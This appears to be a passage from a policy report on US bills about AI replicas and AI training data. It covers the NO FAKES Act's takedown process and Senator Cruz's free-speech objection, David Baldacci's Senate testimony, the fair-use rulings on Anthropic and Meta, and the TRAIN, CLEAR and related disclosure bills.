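The uploader can object by sending a counter-notice. They must sign it by hand in front of a notary, provide an address and telephone number, agree to be sued in federal court, and explain under penalty of perjury why the removal was a mistake. If the site decides to restore the song, it sends McBride a copy of the counter-notice and waits at least 14 days. It then restores the song unless she or her label has sued.

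Under the July 2024 bill, it was the uploader who had to sue before a platform could restore material. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) called the new procedure the most significant change in the bill. Under that procedure, McBride's hope of staying out of court depends on the uploader not objecting or the site choosing to leave the song down.

If McBride doesn't know who uploaded the song, she can ask a federal court clerk for a subpoena requiring the site to identify them. She has three years to sue from when she discovered the song or should have discovered it. She must prove that the uploader knew the use was unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out, and the uploader can't use a "made with AI" label as a defence.

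She can recover her actual losses plus the defendant's profits from the song, or these fixed amounts if they are larger:

| Defendant | Fixed damages for one song |
|---|---|
| Individual uploader | $5,000 |
| Company that isn't an online service | $25,000 |
| Site that ignored her notice but had made a good-faith effort to follow the rules | $25,000 |
| Site that ignored her notice and had made no such effort | $5,000 per copy, display or transmission, up to $750,000 |

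If each play counts as a transmission, a site in the last row would reach the maximum after 150 plays. A site that removed the song when it received McBride's notice would owe nothing. A court could add punitive damages if the defendant knew the conduct was illegal. The defendant would pay McBride's legal fees if she won, but she would pay the defendant's fees only if she lost and the court found she had sued in bad faith.

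### The committee vote and Cruz's objection

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, supported the bill in a letter with 16,000 signatures. Its president, the actor Sean Astin, welcomed the new version in May and also testified to the House in 2026. On June 18, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by a unanimous voice vote, as Donaldson (2026) reported.

Cruz sits on that committee and had supported the bill there. But when Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent on September 30, he objected. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), he said the bill wasn't ready because it might affect free speech. He offered to work with Blackburn on it. Coons answered that the bill had already been through hearings, technical review and markups, and called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

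Cruz and Blackburn had other disagreements by then. Over the summer, negotiators had tried to combine NO FAKES with rules on children's online safety and a federal override of state AI laws. Cruz told Trump in the Oval Office that the package could not realistically pass the Senate. It is unclear how much this dispute affected Cruz's objection, but he had voted for the bill in June despite his free speech concerns.

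A single senator's objection can block unanimous consent. Senate leaders can still schedule an ordinary debate and vote, but this uses up floor time, and ending debate usually takes 60 votes. Senator Cory Booker once blocked Cruz's own request to pass TAKE IT DOWN by unanimous consent, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz’s Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’*, but that bill later became law. NO FAKES will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

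### Would the bill silence satire?

Cruz asked whether the bill could apply to satire from sites like *The Onion*, or to the AI-generated images and videos that Trump shares on social media. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had objected more broadly before the committee vote. Writing for EFF in *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) described the bill as another layer of internet censorship, built on a property right in a person's look, voice and "general style". Mullin (2026), in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News*, argued that it would make lawful speech easier to suppress. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, also opposed the bill.

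EFF was wrong about style, because the bill covers only highly realistic replicas that people can readily identify as a particular person's voice or likeness. Anyone could still write a song in McBride's style and sing it in their own voice, or draw a cartoon of her.

*The Onion* would have a good defence in court. The bill does not cover its written articles, and the exemption for satire would probably cover a realistic fake video of a politician saying something absurd. Trump's posts are harder to classify. A video that plainly mocks an opponent looks like satire or commentary, but one that viewers take for real footage might not qualify. The exemption also requires the satire to be "bona fide" and consistent with the public interest, and judges would have to decide what those words mean.

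Blackburn replied that the bill did not threaten free speech and was aimed at online scams that would clearly be illegal offline. This doesn't really answer Cruz, because the right applies even when no one is deceived or loses money. For example, it covers an openly labelled AI song that someone gives away for free. The sponsors had good reason to go beyond fraud, since performers also wanted to stop fakes that misrepresented them without selling anything. But a law that broad will apply to some legitimate speech unless the exemptions work well.

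The bill's exemptions for parody, satire and news may work less well on platforms than in court. In 2025, Coons asked Carlos whether fear of lawsuits would lead platforms to remove too much. She said the exemptions were one reason YouTube felt comfortable with the bill. But someone at YouTube would have to decide whether each video qualified, on a site that receives 500 hours of uploads every minute.

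A senator might send a site a notice demanding the removal of a satirical video that contains a realistic replica of the senator. If the site takes the video down, it has no liability under the bill. If it leaves the video up and a court later decides that the satire exemption doesn't apply, the site could owe at least $25,000. The bill limits the senator to actual damages if the site reasonably believed the material wasn't a digital replica, but that doesn't help here, because the video obviously is a replica and the only question is whether it is lawful satire.

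The satirist can respond with a counter-notice, but only by giving up anonymity. Even then, the site doesn't have to restore the video, and if it does, the video will have been offline for at least two weeks. During an election campaign, that could be long enough to make the video worthless.

The bill has one substantial safeguard against this. Someone who knowingly sends a false notice owes at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exemptions in good faith counts as knowing. This should discourage record companies and politicians with lawyers from sending careless complaints. It does less for a satirist who can't afford to sue, or against a senator who honestly but wrongly believes that the video isn't satire. Congress could fix much of the problem by extending the reasonable-belief protection to sites that think an exemption applies. They could then leave up a video like this one without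 risking the fixed damages.

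## David Baldacci and the bills on training data

Senator Josh Hawley had asked YouTube about AI training at the NO FAKES hearing in May 2025. On July 16, he chaired a hearing on the subject in the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on crime. It dealt mainly with AI companies that had downloaded books from pirate websites. The best-known witness was David Baldacci, a thriller writer and former trial lawyer who had written 60 novels.

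### What Baldacci told the senators

Baldacci testified that his son had used ChatGPT to generate a plot in the style of his father's novels. Within seconds the program returned three pages, with plot lines, twists and character names from "pretty much every book I'd ever written", according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Too Big to Prosecute* (2026). He said he felt as though he had been robbed of his whole adult life's work.

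He then disputed the argument that a model learns from books the way an aspiring writer does. He had read everything by John Irving in college, yet none of his own novels sounded anything like Irving's. He said this was because he couldn't remember every line Irving wrote, whereas AI could. He also said he had read Irving because he loved the stories, while AI companies used books as a shortcut for teaching their software.

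Baldacci was willing to sell licences. He already licensed his novels to foreign publishers and to film and television companies, and said he would listen to any offer.

He left his detailed requests for his written statement. Baldacci (2025), in *Statement of David Baldacci*, asked Congress for three things:

1. Copyright owners should be able to get court orders blocking access to foreign piracy sites.
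2. AI companies should have to disclose any unlicensed copyrighted works they used in training.
3. AI-generated content should carry a label, so that nobody buys it thinking a human author wrote it.

The Authors Guild, a professional organisation for writers, had been promoting the same three proposals. It worked closely with Baldacci before the hearing, and its chief executive and president came to support him and speak with senators. The requests and income figures in his statement came from the Guild, but the story about his son was his own.

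### Testing his evidence

The ChatGPT outline showed that the model had a lot of information about Baldacci's novels, and he told Senator Peter Welch of Vermont that someone must have fed it the books. But a model could also pick up plots and character names from reviews, summaries and fan pages. He had better evidence from a class action, a lawsuit in which a few people sue on behalf of a large group. He had seen a database of books used for training, and he thought the companies had conceded taking at least 44 of his novels. Baldacci and other authors joined the Guild in suing OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

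Baldacci overstated how much text AI models retain. Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, also testified. His *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Lee, 2025) quotes a court ruling on Llama, Meta's language model. Neither side's expert in that case thought Llama could reproduce more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books, even with prompts designed to extract them. Other models may retain more, but 50 words is far less than every line.

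Baldacci also wrote that authors' median income had fallen by 42 percent. That fall took place between 2009 and 2018, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so generative AI can't explain it. Baldacci presented the figure as a sign of how precarious writing already was. His more recent figure, a median of just over $20,000 for full-time authors, is for 2022 and also provides almost no evidence about AI's effects. To show harm from AI, he relied on reports to the Guild that AI-generated competitors were appearing for sale on or before the release dates of many expected bestsellers. He gave no estimate of the lost sales.

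His broadest claim was that "every major large language model in commercial use today was trained on pirated books". The evidence varies by company:

- **Meta:** The evidence is strong. Pritt (2025), in *Testimony of Maxwell V. Pritt*, described internal documents from a lawsuit in which he represents authors against the company. Meta downloaded 2.2 million books from the pirate site Library Genesis, considered spending up to $200 million on licences, and then stopped trying to license text in April 2023. A memo recorded that after the question went up to Mark Zuckerberg, the AI team had approval to use Library Genesis for Llama 3.
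- **Anthropic:** A court found that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. But when it later settled with authors, Anthropic said it had not used pirated works to build any model it released publicly.
- **OpenAI:** Pritt's written testimony said only that it "used LibGen too".
- **Google:** Neither Pritt nor Baldacci offered any evidence about its models.

Pritt also quoted a boast by Anna's Archive, another pirate site, that virtually all the major companies building language models had contacted it. The site had an obvious interest in saying so, and companies that contacted it didn't necessarily train on its books. Baldacci was right that the practice went well beyond one bad actor, but the hearing didn't establish that every major model was trained on pirated books.

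### The rulings on Anthropic and Meta

Three weeks before the hearing, two federal judges in San Francisco issued the first major rulings on whether training a language model on books is fair use. Both ruled for the AI company on that question, but for quite different reasons.

On June 23, 2025, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training of its models on books was fair use because it was highly transformative, meaning it served a very different purpose from the books. He also approved of its buying and scanning printed books. But he held that the company had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies, and he left damages for trial.

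Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not produced enough evidence that it harmed the market for their books. He thought companies would usually need to pay for the books they trained on, since their models could flood the market with competing works. Lawyers call this theory market dilution. Karla Ortiz had made a similar complaint about image generators in 2023.

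The judges also disagreed about Baldacci's John Irving argument. Alsup compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria rejected this kind of comparison. He noted that a model learns by guessing missing words billions or trillions of times, which people don't do when they read a book, and that Meta was building a tool that could generate a wide range of text for its users. His argument is better than Baldacci's because it doesn't depend on how much the model remembers.

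### Lee's case for waiting

Lee was the only one of the five witnesses to defend the companies' position on fair use. He agreed with the outcomes of both cases but thought each judge had gone too far in remarks that weren't needed to decide them. He accepted that training might not be fair use if a model routinely reproduced protected text. He also pointed out that university researchers, not technology companies, had discovered that models improve when they train on much larger datasets.

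Alsup had suggested that downloading a pirated copy could never be fair use. Lee replied that some exceptions in the Copyright Act require a lawfully made copy, but the fair use section does not. He also warned that only wealthy companies could afford to buy and scan millions of books, so a strict rule would shut out small companies and independent researchers.

Lee disagreed with Chhabria, arguing that no novelist owns a genre, so if a model writes a romance that copies no protected expression, the sales it takes from other romances shouldn't count against the company that trained it. Chhabria admitted that this kind of harm, called market dilution, had never made a difference in a case before. But judges weighing fair use consider the market for the original, and a company that copies thousands of romances to build a model that writes romances plainly affects that market. Lee's argument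 is stronger against a claim that the new romance itself infringes copyright.

Lee argued that staying ahead of China was in the national interest. Hawley asked whether Baldacci wasn't also a US citizen, and suggested that Lee meant the interests of certain corporations. Lee acknowledged to Senator Dick Durbin, the senior Democrat, that AI companies would be the direct beneficiaries of a fair use ruling.

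Michael Smith, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, said people had made similar predictions about music piracy in the early 2000s. Courts ruled against Napster, and licensed services such as Spotify followed. He added that authors can't bargain properly while a company can threaten to take their books if they refuse its offer. Bhamati Viswanathan of New England Law School also favoured licensing, and said that in some ways Congress didn't need a new law for it.

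Lee wanted Congress to leave the 44 pending lawsuits to the courts. In *Questions for the Record*, his later written answers to Senator Amy Klobuchar, Baldacci (2025) said that most authors have neither the time nor the money for a long fight against the world's largest companies. He described his own class action as disruptive and costly.

### The Anthropic settlement and the law now

The day after the hearing, Alsup allowed the authors suing Anthropic to represent a class of copyright owners. This put the company at serious financial risk, even though it had won the part of the case about training. The class turned out to cover about 480,000 works. Statutory damages run from $750 to $150,000 per work, with the highest amounts reserved for wilful infringement, so a jury could in theory have awarded between $360 million and $72 billion.

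In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per work before legal fees, and to destroy the pirated files. Many authors have to share the money with their publishers. The class covered far fewer works than the seven million downloads because it left out duplicates and books whose owners hadn't registered them with the Copyright Office in time.

The settlement partly addresses Baldacci's point about cost, since hundreds of thousands of copyright owners could share one set of lawyers. But it compensates them for the piracy, not for the training. Under Alsup's ruling, a company that wants to train on a Baldacci novel can buy one printed copy and scan it, and Baldacci would get at most the royalty on a single sale.

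Lee had suggested that if ChatGPT could really generate copies of Baldacci's novels, authors should say so in their lawsuits. The authors suing OpenAI did include a claim about its outputs, and in October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss it after looking at ChatGPT's summaries of George R. R. Martin's fantasy novels.

*How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reported in late November 2026 that the courts still hadn't settled whether training is fair use. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reported eight new AI copyright lawsuits that month. The courts have been clearer about human authorship. Ashley Irwin and Ortiz both asked in 2023 for copyright to be reserved for human authors, and in 2025 a federal appeals court confirmed that the Copyright Act already requires a human author.

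### Bills that match his requests

Members of Congress had filed bills on all three of Baldacci's subjects before he testified:

| Bill | First filed | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disclosure Act | June 2023 | Labels |
| Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act | April 2024 | Disclosure of training data |
| COPIED Act | July 2024 | Labels and consent to training |
| TRAIN Act | November 2024 | Disclosure of training data |
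| Foreign Anti-Digital Piracy Act | January 2025 | Site blocking |
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | July 21, 2025 | A right to sue over training |
| Block BEARD Act | July 2025, after the hearing | Site blocking |
| CLEAR Act | February 10, 2026 | Disclosure of training data |

Adam Schiff, a California Democrat then in the House, introduced the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act. It would have made developers send the Copyright Office a summary of the copyrighted works in their training data before releasing a model. It expired in January 2025. Schiff, by then a senator, and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, filed an expanded version, the CLEAR Act. The Snell & Wilmer law firm's *Legislation Watch for AI Developers and Registered Copyright Owners* (2026) listed the Authors Guild and SAG-AFTRA among the CLEAR Act's supporters.

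Under the U.S. Senate's *CLEAR Act* (2026), a company that trained a new model on 44 Baldacci novels would have to file a notice at least 30 days before using the model commercially or releasing it. The notice would describe each registered work in the training data, and Baldacci could look for his books in a public database.

If the company filed nothing, he could sue. The court could impose a penalty of at least $5,000, but the money would go to the Copyright Office, and no company would pay more than $2.5 million in penalties a year, a trivial sum for a company like Meta. A court order to stop using his novels until the company filed its notice would be more of a threat, particularly just before a release. Developers would also have to file notices for models already in use, though the bill's deadlines could give them about 13 months after it became law.

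The U.S. Senate's *TRAIN Act* (2025) would leave authors to request training records themselves. Welch promoted the bill at the hearing and reintroduced it on July 24, 2025, with Marsha Blackburn, Hawley and Schiff. Baldacci would have to swear that he believed in good faith that a developer had used his books. A court clerk would then issue a subpoena for records identifying which of his works the developer had used. He couldn't ask about other authors' books or share the records without permission. If the developer ignored the subpoena, a court would presume that it had copied his work unless it proved otherwise.

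Both bills would give authors the information that Dan Navarro asked for in 2023. The CLEAR Act suits Baldacci's request better, because authors wouldn't have to suspect a particular company first. But neither bill decides whether training is fair use, so a company could comply with either one and still use all 44 of Baldacci's novels without paying him.

House members filed a matching TRAIN Act on January 22, 2026. Robertson (2026), in *AI transparency bill TRAIN Act introduced in US House*, called this a milestone for a bill that had languished in the Senate. Giella still listed the TRAIN Act as a proposal in November. PolicyRisk's *CLEAR Act* showed no progress on the CLEAR Act beyond its introduction.

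Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, introduced the Foreign Anti-Digital Piracy Act, which would let copyright owners ask a federal court to make large internet providers block a foreign piracy site. Senators Thom Tillis, Chris Coons, Blackburn and Schiff followed with the Block BEARD Act. Baldacci had good reason to want such a law. Courts had ordered Library Genesis to pay $15 million in 2017 and $30 million in 2024, but it kept operating. The FBI seized 240 web domains from another site, Z-Library, but it soon came back under new ones.

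Site blocking would probably do more against ordinary readers who pirate books than against AI companies. Pritt said Meta had downloaded pirated works through rented Amazon servers so that the activity couldn't be traced to Meta's own. A blocking order to a home broadband provider wouldn't necessarily stop that, and it wouldn't affect the copies companies already have. Legis1's *House Committee Weighs Copyright, AI and Anti-Piracy Web Reforms* (2026) describes a June 30, 2026, hearing at which Darrell Issa's House subcommittee discussed foreign piracy. Congress had still not passed a site-blocking law by then.

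The AI Disclosure Act, by Representative Ritchie Torres of New York, would have required AI output to carry a disclaimer, which was close to what Baldacci wanted. It expired in January 2025. The COPIED Act, which Maria Cantwell and Blackburn filed again in April 2025, would instead require companies that sell AI content tools to let users attach information about a work's origin, and would ban removing that information to deceive people. Users would not have to attach it, so a person selling a fake Baldacci novel could leave it out. The bill may be more useful to authors because it would also require companies to get the owner's consent before training on works that carry this information.

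### Hawley's bill and the White House

Five days after the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which went further than anything Baldacci had requested. *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* (2025), from Hawley's office, presented the bill as a follow-up to the hearing.

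The U.S. Senate's *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025) would let people sue anyone who uses their "covered data" without clear prior consent. Covered data includes any copyrighted work created by an individual, whether or not it is registered. Consent to share the data with other companies would not count if it were buried in the terms of service, which addresses the complaint Hawley made to YouTube in May.

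The claim would exist outside the Copyright Act, and the bill contains no fair use exception. Ortiz had asked for this kind of claim in 2023. A winner would receive the largest of actual losses, three times the profits from using the data, or $1,000. The $1,000 is per person, so Baldacci would be guaranteed only $1,000 for all 44 of his novels, less than the Anthropic settlement pays for one book. Three times the profits could be worth far more, but he would have to show how much of a company's profit came from his novels, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate that.

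The bill's main weakness is its breadth. Covered data also includes any information that someone could reasonably link to a particular person, and the bill isn't clearly limited to AI. Read literally, it would let a politician sue a newspaper for publishing facts about them without permission. Courts would probably not allow that under the First Amendment, but the bill has no exception for news. CongressDocket's *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025) recorded no action on the bill after it was referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was filed.

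The White House largely avoided copyright in the AI Action Plan it published on July 23, 2025, as IAPP's *Fair use or free ride* noted. It took a position on copyright in its March 2026 legislative framework for AI. The framework also supports a federal law against distributing or commercially using AI replicas of people without their permission, with exceptions for parody, satire, news and other protected speech.

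The administration believes that training AI on copyrighted works is lawful, but it accepts that others disagree and wants the courts to decide. It asks Congress not to interfere, which is close to Lee's advice and rules out a bill like Hawley's. The framework suggests letting copyright owners negotiate payment from AI companies collectively without breaking antitrust law. Irwin had asked for that in 2023, but he also wanted Congress to require consent. The framework says a law on collective licensing should not address when a company needs a licence, so a company that believes its training is fair use could still refuse to negotiate.
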